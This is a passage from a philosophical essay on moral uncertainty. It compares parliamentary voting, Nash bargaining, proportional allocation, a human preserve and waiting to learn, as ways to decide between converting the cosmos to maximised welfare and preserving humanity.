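Suppose that p, the credence in total utilitarianism, is 0.6, and that CONVERT and NEVER are the only options. Sixty delegates vote for CONVERT and 40 for NEVER. They have nothing to bargain over, since any change in the odds that helps one group hurts the other. CONVERT gets the most votes and all humans die. If the lottery were real, humans would survive with probability 0.4. The delegates' belief in the lottery makes no difference here, because it protects minorities only by encouraging compromise, and none is possible.

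Humans still do far better under the parliament, where conversion needs a majority, than under expected choiceworthiness on a common scale of lives, which favored conversion whenever p was above about 10⁻⁴³. But the vote doesn't reflect how wrong the survival delegates think conversion is. A participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out that this happens in any single decision, which leaves the parliament open to the same charge of recklessness as My Favourite Theory.

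The survival delegates might do better if they had something to trade. Suppose the delegates also vote, in the same session, on ten minor issues on which the two groups disagree. The survival delegates need 11 more votes on conversion to win by 51 to 49, and they can offer 40 votes on each minor issue, or 400 in all.

This works if the utilitarians care enough about the minor issues. Suppose conversion is worth 1 unit to each group, but each minor issue is worth 0.1 units to the utilitarians and 0.01 to the survival delegates. A utilitarian gains by trading a vote on conversion for more than ten votes on minor issues, and the survival delegates gain by giving fewer than 100. If they give 20 minor votes for each conversion vote, they get 20 conversion votes and NEVER wins by 60 to 40. They can still get a majority if they have to give as many as 36.

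In the original case, the utilitarians value each percentage point of probability that conversion goes ahead at 10⁵⁴ lives. Suppose they value each minor issue at ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. If the survival delegates gave up all 400 votes, the utilitarians would gain 4 × 10¹⁰ lives. They would lose more than 10⁴³ times as much by trading away a single vote on conversion.

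Adding more minor issues would not help unless their total value was very large. To gain 11 votes on conversion, the survival delegates must give up a 40% say in everything else, and the utilitarians must value that more than an 11% say in conversion. The other issues together must therefore be worth more than 27.5% as much to the utilitarians as conversion. If conversion matters to them four times as much as everything else combined, they will not trade away a majority. The minority in Bostrom's example could secure the donation by trading votes because the egoists hardly cared about it. The egoists would not trade away their votes on conversion, because it would kill the person they represent.

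Another suggestion in the thread was to add dummy bills that the parliament would never carry out, so that delegates facing a single decision had something to trade. If a dummy bill concerned a fictional cosmos ten times the size of ours, the survival delegates could trade their votes on it for enough votes to secure NEVER. But if it concerned something the survival delegates fear more than extinction, the utilitarians could use it to win their votes. Whoever wrote the dummy bills could therefore decide whether humans survive.

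### Bargaining without votes

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and make the bargaining precise. They use the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, which selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each gets without agreement. In their version, credences serve as exponents, so that more probable theories have more influence. The best option x is the one that maximizes

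(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × …

where u₁(x) is the choiceworthiness of x on theory 1, d₁ is the choiceworthiness on theory 1 of what happens without agreement, and p₁ is the credence in theory 1. The options include lotteries as well as definite acts, which they call pure options. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a million multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same and the theories need no common scale. Dividing a theory into identical copies also changes nothing, because the exponents add up.

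The disagreement point is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. In a wage negotiation this might be a strike, but moral theories do not really negotiate, so no actual event fixes their disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst available result for each theory, a lottery that picks each theory's favorite option with probability equal to the credence assigned to that theory, and a fixed default such as doing nothing.

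Take the worst results first, with p = 0.6. If q is the probability of CONVERT, the product is

(q × 10⁵⁶)^0.6 × ((1 − q) × 10¹³)^0.4.

The two large numbers are constants, so they do not affect which q is best. The remaining product, q^0.6 × (1 − q)^0.4, is highest at q = 0.6, so humans survive with probability 0.4. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two opposed theories, two pure options and a disagreement point at the worst results, the chance of each option equals the credence in the theory that favors it.

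Starting from the lottery gives the same answer, because no other option is better for one theory without being worse for the other. *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a set of slides by Greaves, describes someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. The Nash solution is to eat meat with probability 90%, however serious the wrong would be.

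The solution can take stakes into account when there are more options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She faces two separate choices, one between killing one person and letting two die, and the other between giving money to reduce extinction risk and giving it to help homeless people. In each cell of the table, the first number is the utilitarian value and the second is the common-sense value.

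| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny treats this as one choice among four options, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which follows each theory on the issue that matters more by its standards. If she treats the choices separately, the solution is to flip a coin for each choice. She could then end up killing one person and helping the homeless, which is bad on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds and consider it a serious objection, because any division of life into separate decisions seems arbitrary.

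A fixed default can make the result independent of the credences, as long as neither is zero. If humans survive in an unconverted cosmos unless the parties agree otherwise, the survival delegates lose from any agreement that makes conversion possible, so the only agreement they can accept is NEVER. This holds even if the survival theory has just 1% of the credence. If a machine is already going to convert the cosmos unless the parties agree to stop it, the utilitarians can refuse every alternative, and CONVERT is certain even if utilitarianism has just 1%.

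The Nash solution also differs from expected choiceworthiness because it is averse to moral risk. Suppose two theories are equally probable and a fair coin will be tossed. Act a has a value of 2 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2 if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Act b has a value of 2 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2 either way. Both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. If disagreement has a value of 0 on both theories, a has a Nash product of 1.5 and b about 1.41, so the Nash solution favors a.

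The Nash solution allows someone torn between two charities to split a donation between them, which can look like sensible caution. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that it rates tossing a weighted coin to decide which charity gets all the money as equally good, and they doubt that people who want to split their donations would agree. As a compromise, the 60% chance of extinction in the conversion case has the same weakness, since one side gets nothing whichever way the lottery turns out.

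In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. Their published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which is better.

### What the rules leave out

Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but acknowledged that he had no full specification of it. In the Nash version, a threat changes the disagreement point. Suppose the utilitarians could threaten an outcome that the survival theory ranks below extinction, such as prolonged torment for everyone on Earth followed by death. They would lose almost nothing by this compared with 10⁵⁶ lives. At p = 0.6, the Nash solution would be certain conversion if the survival theory ranked the threatened outcome below CONVERT by at least two thirds of the 10¹³ lives it assigns to extinction. At p = 1%, the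 gap would have to be at least 99 times 10¹³ lives.

The same thing can happen without a threat. If the disagreement point depends on the worst available results, adding the torment option would lower it, even though neither side would choose that option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who receives three serious proposals and one to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. The last proposal should not affect how he chooses among the others, so they suggest that, when setting the disagreement point, we ignore any option that is worse than some alternative on every theory. This rule solves the problem of the added option but not the problem of the threat.

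Bostrom's proposal also had no rule for setting the agenda, and when the option with the most votes wins, the result can depend on how the options are listed. Suppose the 60 utilitarians disagree about what to build. Thirty-five want hedonium, 25 want minds with richer experiences, and each group sees little value in the other's plan. If the ballot offers CONVERT and NEVER, CONVERT wins by 60 to 40. If it lists the two kinds of conversion separately, NEVER wins with 40 votes against 35 and 25. Utilitarians who knew the real rule would join forces, but those who believe in the lottery have no reason to, because agreeing to divide the galaxies between the two plans in proportion to their votes would give each group the same expected value as voting separately.

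A majority might also try to remove its opponents. A contributor to the thread reported that two workshops in Boston had considered an AI whose values came from such a parliament. If the AI builds a more powerful successor, delegates may vote for one that represents only their own theories, and none of the voting systems the participants tried reliably prevented this. In the conversion case, the 60 utilitarians could vote to have no survival delegates in future sessions. Delegates might agree not to do this before they know who will get the first opportunity, but some might prefer to gamble on getting it themselves.

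Nihilism is also a problem for the formal version. Greaves notes in her slides that the Nash solution gives almost no guidance to someone with any credence in a theory that assigns equal value to every outcome. No agreement is a gain according to that theory, so one factor in the product is always zero, which makes the product zero for every option.

### Proportionality

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine that Jane wants to give away her fortune. On one moral theory, she should fund deworming pills for children overseas. On another, she should support local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, a principle they call Proportionality. They observe that Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, appears to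 use something like it when it divides its funds among different worldviews.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness rarely leads to such a division. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in the deworming theory and 40% in the soup-kitchen theory, and each theory makes its favored cause five times as choiceworthy per dollar as the other. If she gives d percent of the money to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d, which is highest when she gives all of it to deworming.

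Kaczmarek and his coauthors propose Moral Marketplace Theory. Each moral theory's representative receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory, and may spend it or make contracts with the others. The disagreement point is the outcome if they make no contract and each spends its share as it likes. Jane's representatives have nothing to offer each other, so she splits her money.

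In another case, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which holds that it is wrong to have children. The first recommends a fertility charity and the second a contraception charity. If she funds both equally, their effects cancel out. Mosquito nets have some value under both theories, so the representatives agree to spend everything on those.

Unlike Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Kaczmarek and his coauthors use a Nash product without credences as exponents, so the result depends on how one counts theories. If Jane's 50% credence in total utilitarianism were split evenly between two nearly identical versions, total utilitarianism would contribute two factors to the product instead of one. With the values that Kaczmarek and his coauthors assign to the three charities, about 1% of the money would then go to the fertility charity.

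Many moral choices do not involve resources that people can divide. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone who can stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man, George, into its path. She has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. One way to extend their theory is to give each representative a lottery ticket, which leaves George with a 10% chance of being pushed. The other is to let the representatives bargain as if a lottery would be held and then choose the option with the highest probability, which spares him. Kaczmarek and colleagues do not settle on either approach. One of them finds it plausible to randomize in this case, while another finds it wildly unattractive.

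With p at 0.6, their lottery gives humans a 40% chance of survival, and their other rule leads to CONVERT. They answer the problem of small worlds by defining a person's options as the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should treat them as one choice. This gives a good answer in her case, but considering more issues together does not help the survival delegates if conversion matters far more to the utilitarians than everything else. The survival delegates would do better if the choice were not all or nothing. Galaxies can be divided, as Jane's fortune can, and the utilitarians would lose only one part in 10¹¹ of what they want by giving up one galaxy.

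## Dividing the cosmos between humans and maximized welfare

After describing the hedonium machine in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that it could achieve almost as much good, as a fraction of the total, while harming us much less, if it converted everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to maximize pleasure, and humans and other animals could build civilizations in the Milky Way that last for billions of years. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, he admits that anyone who prefers this, as he is inclined to, lacks an "unconditional lexically dominant preference" for acting permissibly, meaning one that outranks all others, whatever the amounts involved. He thinks a person can lack such a preference and still give morality great weight.

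He has to admit this because hedonistic utilitarianism is true in his example and the machine knows it, so the preserve gives people what they want at the expense of what is right. But someone unsure whether to accept total utilitarianism or the survival theory can choose SPLIT without putting anything ahead of morality, because it does almost as well as possible on the first theory and perfectly well on the second.

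### Two other proposals

Baum and Owe call their version the Earth-Cosmos Binary. Earth and some region around it remain a home for humans and other Earth life, while the rest of the accessible cosmos undergoes "radical optimization". This means rearranging it to score as highly as possible on some standard of value. They leave open where the boundary should run, which standard to use, and what should happen inside the preserved region.

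Their main argument is that neither side has to give up much. The Sun is one of 10¹¹ to 10¹² stars in the Milky Way, so the preserve could include the whole Solar System, or even the galaxy, and still leave nearly all of the cosmos for optimization. Humans have hardly used the rest, apart from observing it and sending five probes toward interstellar space. People who could remake the cosmos might also go to war over whether to do it, and a plan that leaves Earth alone gives the builders of the technology and their opponents something to agree on. The division might even be the best outcome, and not only a compromise. If preservation has finite value, it could be worth more than optimization on Earth, because of the biosphere, and less everywhere else.

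Baum and Owe acknowledge that they cannot definitively reject the opposite view, that Earth should be optimized too. They find it less convincing that humans and optimized beings should live side by side, since they doubt that much of Earth would survive the mixing. If a better method of optimization is found after the nearest regions have already been optimized, replacing those regions would raise the same dilemma as replacing humans. Baum and Owe therefore suggest leaving those regions alone and using the new method farther out, which would leave the preserve surrounded by one or more rings of outdated utilitronium.

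They also recommend the preserve as a hedge against technical failure, because Earth would still have value if the optimized regions turned out to have none. A total utilitarian would want this hedge only if failure were practically certain. If the preserve held 10²⁴ people, Häggström's figure for a thriving Milky Way, converting it too would have higher expected welfare if conversion had more than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

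Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Policy A gives humans everything, B gives super-beneficiaries everything, and C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, they think C may be "90+%" as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world so much richer that 0.01% of its wealth would far exceed everything humans own today. Making C more likely and both A and B less likely therefore seems attractive before anyone knows which policy will win.

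They note that some ways of handling uncertainty about population ethics would give all resources to super-beneficiaries, even if that is probably not the best use of them. They find it more plausible that we should set some aside for existing humans, even if that is probably not the best use.

### Why the bargain looks cheap

A theory is linear in resources if, according to it, ten times the resources always produce ten times the value. Total utilitarianism is linear because the last galaxy can hold as much welfare as the first. A theory is satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it completely. The survival theory is satiable because it requires only a good human future, and a second galaxy adds nothing to that.

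*Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a future based on this difference. "Mundane" values, such as raising children or having weekend parties, concern what happens near Earth and soon. "Exotic" values, such as maximizing total well-being, apply equally to distant galaxies. Suppose each side values its favorite kind of resources 100 times as much as the other kind. Splitting both kinds equally gives each side 50.5 points, while giving mundane values everything nearby and exotic values everything far away gives each side 100. The essay presents this arrangement as fair and desirable, but estimates its likelihood at only about 5% by multiplying rough probabilities for four premises.

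### What a preserve costs in the conversion case

SPLIT and NEVER are equally good on the survival theory, so SPLIT is better for anyone with any credence in total utilitarianism. The remaining choice is between SPLIT and CONVERT.

Start with the Nash bargaining solution, with credences as exponents. Let c be the credence in the survival theory and x the number of galaxies kept for humans, and let the disagreement point be zero, meaning no utilitronium and no humans. Assume that the survival theory's gain rises in proportion to x until humans have one galaxy and then stops. Up to that point, the solution maximizes

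(10¹¹ − x)^(1 − c) × x^c.

Without the limit of one galaxy, this would be highest at x = c × 10¹¹, which allocates galaxies in proportion to the credence in each theory. One galaxy is enough under the survival theory, so humans get the whole preserve whenever c is greater than 10⁻¹¹. Someone who was 99.99% sure of total utilitarianism would still have to leave the Milky Way to humans. Range normalization gives the same threshold.

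The outcome here also depends on the disagreement point. If disagreement leads to a lottery between CONVERT and NEVER, with odds set by the credence in each theory, the preserve is guaranteed only if credence in the survival theory is above about three in a million. Below that, humans have some chance of survival. If conversion is the default, the utilitarians refuse SPLIT, just as they refused NEVER.

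Expected value on the common scale of lives gives a very different answer. CONVERT beats SPLIT whenever

p × 10⁴⁵ > (1 − p) × 10¹³,

which is true once p, the credence in total utilitarianism, exceeds about 10⁻³². This is a far higher threshold than the 10⁻⁴³ at which CONVERT beat NEVER, but nobody's credence in total utilitarianism is that low either.

The preserve could be smaller. If the Milky Way has 10¹¹ stars and each yields an equal share of the galaxy's welfare, keeping one solar system for humans would mean 10³⁴ fewer lives.

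| Preserve | Lives forgone | Nash bargaining keeps the preserve if credence in the survival theory is above | Expected value chooses CONVERT if credence in total utilitarianism is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solar system | 10³⁴ | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²¹ |
| One galaxy | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻³² |
| 0.01% of all galaxies, as in policy C | 10⁵² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³⁹ |

Each row assumes that the preserve in question is just enough to satisfy the survival theory.

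At ordinary credences, even the smallest preserve humans could live in would fail the expected-value test. Eight billion people with an average mass of 50 kilograms weigh 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the mass of the Sun. If welfare is proportional to the mass converted, converting their bodies alone would yield as much welfare as about 2 × 10¹⁵ good lives. That is 200 times what is lost when humanity ends, according to the survival theory. CONVERT would therefore have the higher expected value once p passed about half a percent, even if humans needed no air, food or planet.

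The number of reachable galaxies affects only the Nash result. *Stratified Utopia* cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues that humanity would control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before meeting expanding alien civilizations. With 100,000 galaxies, the survival theory would need a credence of one in 100,000 to be allocated the Milky Way. The expected-value threshold would still be 10⁻³², because the welfare forgone in the Milky Way is the same however many other galaxies there are.

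The moral parliament is less reliable than the Nash solution here, even though a compromise is now available. Suppose p is 0.6 and the 40 survival delegates vote for SPLIT. The 60 utilitarians have no reason to join them, because they lose almost nothing from a 40% chance of SPLIT, and CONVERT wins. If the 40 delegates threaten to vote for NEVER, the utilitarians face a 40% chance of losing everything and will agree to SPLIT. But NEVER is no better than SPLIT on the survival theory, so its delegates would be backing NEVER only for leverage, which is close to the blackmail Bostrom wanted to forbid.

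### Whether the fraction matters

Häggström thinks Bostrom's talk of fractions is a mistake. He imagines Bostrom finishing the programming of a superintelligence and choosing between a universe made entirely of hedonium and one made of hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way. The two worlds differ only in the Milky Way, so the rest of the universe is irrelevant to the choice. Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By the standard he has accepted as true, that would be far worse than any other immoral act ever committed on Earth, and Häggström asks how it could be consistent with giving morality great weight. Appealing to the fraction seems to him like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

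The murder comparison is weaker than the rest of the objection. Murder is wrong partly because of what it does to the victim, and the only people who would be killed are the humans in the Milky Way. The 10⁴⁵ happier beings would never exist. A total utilitarian gives this difference no weight, but then cannot use our ordinary horror of murder to support the comparison.

The main objection, which doesn't depend on the comparison, is that on total utilitarianism the loss from the preserve is the welfare it forgoes, whatever fraction of the total that is. Suppose every other galaxy were out of reach. The Milky Way would then be 100% of what is at stake instead of one part in 10¹¹, but keeping it for humans would forgo the same 10⁴⁵ lives. One could defend appealing to the fraction by adopting a theory on which value has an upper limit, so that one more galaxy of bliss adds very little to a hundred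 billion others. But that theory isn't total utilitarianism, and Bostrom's example assumes that hedonistic utilitarianism is true.

Moral uncertainty allows a better reply to Häggström's objection. If each theory should have a share of influence, the fraction measures how much of its aim a theory loses, and one part in 10¹¹ is very little. The objection then applies only to people who add up the theories' stakes on a common scale, and the threshold of 10⁻³² in effect restates the objection.

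The reply has a weakness too, because the fraction depends on which galaxies count as part of the decision. This is the problem of small worlds again. Suppose the other galaxies have already become utilitronium and the two theories bargain over the Milky Way alone. At p = 0.6, a survival theory that calls for humans to have the whole galaxy gets two fifths of it. That is still enormous by human standards, and a survival theory that requires only one solar system would be fully satisfied. Human survival is therefore fairly secure under this method as long as there is something to divide. If the only matter left to bargain over is the humans themselves, they again have a 40% chance of survival.

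Häggström says he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and doesn't know what he would do in that position. He objects only to calling the choice consistent with great moral concern.

### Objections to what happens on the other side

All this assumes that what happens to the rest of the cosmos doesn't matter under the survival theory, but to some people it would. Baum and Owe describe an argument for cosmic preservation, which draws on environmental philosophers who value natural processes even where nothing is alive. On this view, those processes created everything there is, including life on Earth, and imposing our values on other worlds may be another kind of self-centeredness. Baum and Owe are skeptical. They find it almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet would be good, and conclude that improving dead planets probably would be.

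Someone with credence in the cosmic preservation view would find SPLIT much less satisfactory. Suppose a theory assigns 1 to human survival in an untouched cosmos, 0 to CONVERT, and h to human survival with everything outside the preserve converted. It assigns values between h and 1 in proportion to how much of the rest of the cosmos remains untouched. If the disagreement point is again zero for both theories, and we ignore the tiny cost of the preserve, the Nash solution leaves a fraction

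(1 − p) − p × h / (1 − h)

of the cosmos untouched, or none of it if this number is negative. At p = 0.6, the bargain is as cheap as before if h is at least 0.4. If h is 0.2, a quarter of the cosmos has to stay as it is. If h is zero, so that a preserve surrounded by utilitronium is no better than extinction, the share is 40%. The survival side is asking for something the utilitarians value a great deal, and they lose billions of galaxies instead of one. Humans survive in each of these cases, but people who would rather not lose billions of galaxies have a much stronger motive to avoid bargaining at all.

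The utilitarians may also object to the preserve itself, since a galaxy full of wild nature could contain a great deal of suffering. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* raised the general problem that some people consider other people's utopias worse than nothing. If one person sees the natural world as full of suffering and another thinks life in an AI-managed environment is torture, giving each of them half the universe leaves both unhappy. The essay's author replied that this depends on which values people actually have, and that those who worry most about suffering in nature usually care about scale, so they would be more concerned with distant galaxies than with one planet. The author conceded that rival claims to the same holy site, such as the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, are harder to satisfy.

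A bargain may still be possible if the parties agree about something else. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay on bargaining between rival values, uses a dispute between deep ecologists and animal welfarists as an example. It also describes two value systems that oppose each other on one dimension and agree on another. The side that cares more about the shared dimension accepts some loss on the disputed one. For SPLIT, Shulman and Bostrom mention a plausible shared aim of preventing the efficient mass production of misery. Both utilitarians and their critics want to prevent this, so a consensus policy would include measures against it, even if they left humans somewhat worse off.

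### Trade between people with different values

The bargaining so far has been between moral theories in one person's mind, but in practice different people might own the galaxies and could trade with each other for moral reasons. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use Bostrom's division as an example. They imagine that most people have common-sense moral views and a small group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into its own utopia, and the utilitarians take every other accessible galaxy. Both groups get a future that is nearly as good as possible by their own standards, even if one group was a tiny minority before the trade.

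Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should aim to give easily satiable views a small share of cosmic resources, since doing so could take very little from other views. They are much less hopeful about trade between two linear views. Two people who both think worship is what matters but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. A linear survival theory, on which more humans are always better, would be in a similar position. Under the Nash solution it would get 40% of all galaxies at p = 0.6. Humans would do very well, but the utilitarians would have to give up 40% of what they want.

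Human wants that are satiable today may not stay that way. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that once people are rich enough to satisfy their ordinary wants, they may want other things without limit, such as more copies of themselves or galaxies to collect. If everyone bargained now, most people could get nearly all they want from a small share of resources. If they bargained later, their remaining wants might be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy. An early bargain might therefore require the utilitarians to give up less, although it would have to bind people whose wants had changed.

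Threats could also undermine the bargain. For example, Alice can commit to mistreating animals Bob cares about unless he gives her resources. People who care intensely about one small planet are easy targets for this, since threatening Earth means giving up very little when almost all the resources are elsewhere.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) starts from moral public goods, things that many people care about a little for moral reasons, although each would rather someone else provided them. In the essay's main example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself, which only she values, or with "consensium", something everyone values, such as hedonium or a happy civilization. Each person values her own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium, so if they act separately, they all choose simulations.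 If they agree to make consensium instead, there will be a million galaxies of it, which each person values a thousand times as much as one galaxy of her own simulations.

A preserve for humans could be a moral public good. Suppose each of the million owners values the existence of the preserve as much as a thousandth of her own galaxy. Nobody would give up a whole galaxy for it, but if each owner contributed a millionth of a galaxy, she would gain a thousand times what she gave up. However, some will hope to benefit without contributing. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails if one person refuses, and one that needs only 90% of them lets each owner hope that enough others will sign. Forethought therefore thinks government taxation is the best approach for now.

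The same kind of agreement could also provide resources for conversion. The essay lists hedonium as a possible consensus good, or "consensium", and counts large nature preserves in space as having no value. It also considers people with satiable personal wants, who each get one unit of value from the first unit of resources they spend on themselves, nothing from any more, and k from each unit of consensium that anyone makes. A person acting alone keeps her first unit as long as k is less than one. If N people act together, each gives up one unit and gets N × k in return.

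Suppose there are ten billion people and k is one billionth. If everyone gives up her last unit of resources, each person loses 1 and gains 10, so all of them would agree to do it. If the consensium is hedonium and each person needs her last unit to stay alive, they would unanimously agree to human extinction, even though each values her own life a billion times as much as the hedonium her resources could make.

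This happens because each person adds her satiable and linear values together on a single scale, as expected choiceworthiness does with moral theories. Forethought also describes people who spend a fixed share of their resources on each kind of good, regardless of its price. Forethought notes that people give to charity in much this way today, and that the same pattern would appear if each person had a selfish part and an unselfish part that bargained with each other. Acting together does not change the share that such people keep for themselves.

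## Waiting in order to learn what matters

Under expected value, bargaining and the preserve, people decide now what to do with the galaxies, using their current credences. But the people in the conversion case could leave the galaxies alone for a few centuries and think. By then they might know more about which theory is true, and nearly all of the galaxies would still be within reach. WAIT has value because of this possibility. Economists had worked out how to value such possibilities long before philosophers applied the idea to human extinction.

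### Irreversible choices in economics

In 1964 the economist Burton Weisbrod pointed out that people who may never visit a national park would still pay to keep it open, in case they want to go one day. What they would pay came to be called option value, and later economists traced it to people's dislike of risk. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, found a reason to keep the park that applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk. The OECD calls it quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when people are uncertain, can't undo the commitment and can learn more by waiting.

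Suppose, with invented numbers, that a road through a forest is worth 60. The forest is worth either 100 or nothing to later generations, with equal probability, and people will find out which in ten years. The forest is worth 50 on average, so building the road now is better than committing to keep the forest forever. But if people wait, they can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 100 and build the road if it doesn't, for an average of 80. Building now yields only 60, because they will learn the forest's value too late to save it.

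Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a real irreversible decision, whether to build a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are neutral about risk.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value can differ from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Suppose opening the road ten years earlier would bring in another 10, so that building now is worth 70. Waiting is worth 60 without learning and 80 with it, so the quasi-option value is 20. But the information is worth only 10, because without it people would build at once and get 70. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discussed how the environmental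 idea relates to the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found in business investment.

Irreversibility doesn't always favor caution. It does so most reliably when the choice is all or nothing, and may not when people choose how much to build and the benefits don't rise in proportion to the amount built. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that irreversibility favors caution in more cases than economists had recognized, but not when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The choice between CONVERT and NEVER is all or nothing, so the simple version of the result applies to it.

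### Bostrom's argument for keeping options open

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applies this reasoning to the future of humanity. He argues that our present understanding of value might be confused. We may not know which outcomes would be a great success for humanity, or even be able to imagine the best ones. Later people could know more if they have greater intelligence and sounder judgment, but an existential catastrophe would prevent anyone from acting on what they would have learned. He concludes that keeping our ability to tell what is valuable, and to shape the future accordingly, has great option value, and that ideally we would improve that ability too.

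He says that to choose well later, people would need far more knowledge and better judgment, so that they could predict the results of each option and understand their value. They would need better global coordination and far more technology and resources, which would give them more options. Their values would also have to remain uncorrupted, or they might no longer want to do what is good.

Bostrom also gives a simpler argument from moral uncertainty, about an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effects. Someone may be unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but sure that losing it would not be good. She then has a reason to prevent the loss, since no theory she takes seriously favors it. This argument doesn't work against CONVERT, which would be the best act in history if total utilitarianism is true. The case for postponing conversion therefore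 depends on what people might learn by waiting.

In another of his examples, a fully reliable genie offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they would risk choosing a dismally flawed future that looked like the best. A unanimous decision to convert the cosmos would carry the same risk.

The argument is for preserving humanity's ability to choose, and one possible choice is to end humanity. In a footnote, Bostrom writes that humanity would ideally acquire the means of collective euthanasia for the fairly unlikely case that long and careful deliberation favored a quick end. He adds that this ability might be beneficial only if people first became wise enough not to use it by mistake.

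### The value of moral information

MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, made the argument quantitative. He uses the term "moral information" for anything that should change a person's confidence in a moral claim, including an argument, an experience or an intuition. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision the person would make with it, minus that of the decision they would make without it.

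MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with the head of a foundation who has $10 million to give away. If she spends it on malaria nets, she will provide 100,000 years of healthy life. If she spends it on campaigns against caged hens, 380 million hens will live cage-free for a year. She is 99% sure that the hens' improvement has no value, but gives a 1% chance to its being worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen. The campaigns therefore have an expected value of 38,000 years, so she should buy nets. If she could learn the truth for certain, she would have a 1% chance of discovering that the campaigns are worth 3.8 million years. She would then switch to them and gain 3.7 million years. The expected value of the information is therefore 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through nets.

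No philosopher can offer her certainty. If she expects the weight of philosophical argument to be right 90% of the time, consulting it is worth about $2.3 million, and if 75% of the time, about $300,000. At 70% it is worth nothing, because even a verdict in favor of hens would raise her credence from 1% to only 2.3%, and she would still buy nets.

The 2014 thesis applies the method to human extinction. Suppose someone has 80% credence that adding people to the world is bad and 20% that it is good, and each new person counts for one unit either way. If humanity lasts another two million years with ten billion people per century, there will be 2 × 10¹⁴ future people. Immediate extinction then has an expected benefit of 1.2 × 10¹⁴ units.

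Now suppose that 300 years of research would settle the question. If new people are bad, the delay adds 3 × 10¹⁰ of them, an expected loss of 2.4 × 10¹⁰. If new people are good, waiting saves 2 × 10¹⁴ of them, an expected gain of 4 × 10¹³. The gain is more than 1,600 times the loss, so even someone who thinks extinction would probably be good should want humanity to survive for now. MacAskill says the argument holds even if we aren't certain that research will settle the question. The next few centuries contain about 0.02% of the people at stake, while the chance that research will change our view is perhaps 1% or more.

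### WAIT in the conversion case

In that model, the stakes have opposite signs under the two theories but the same size. In the conversion case, the theories don't share a size for the stakes, so the value of waiting depends on the scale used to compare them. The first scale to consider is range normalization, which counts each theory's best outcome as 1, so that CONVERT is worth p and NEVER is worth 1 − p.

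Let q be the chance that people learn which theory is true while they wait, and r the risk that they lose everything in the meantime. If they survive and learn the truth, they choose the best option and get 1. If they survive without learning anything, they follow the more probable theory, as they would have done at the start. Ignoring the cost of delay, the value of WAIT is

(1 − r) × [q + (1 − q) × max(p, 1 − p)].

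With p = 0.6, q = 0.5 and r = 0.05, waiting yields 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.76, compared with 0.6 for CONVERT now. Waiting is better only if r is below 0.25, because at 0.25 it also yields 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The greatest risk worth taking depends on how sure people already are and how likely they are to learn.

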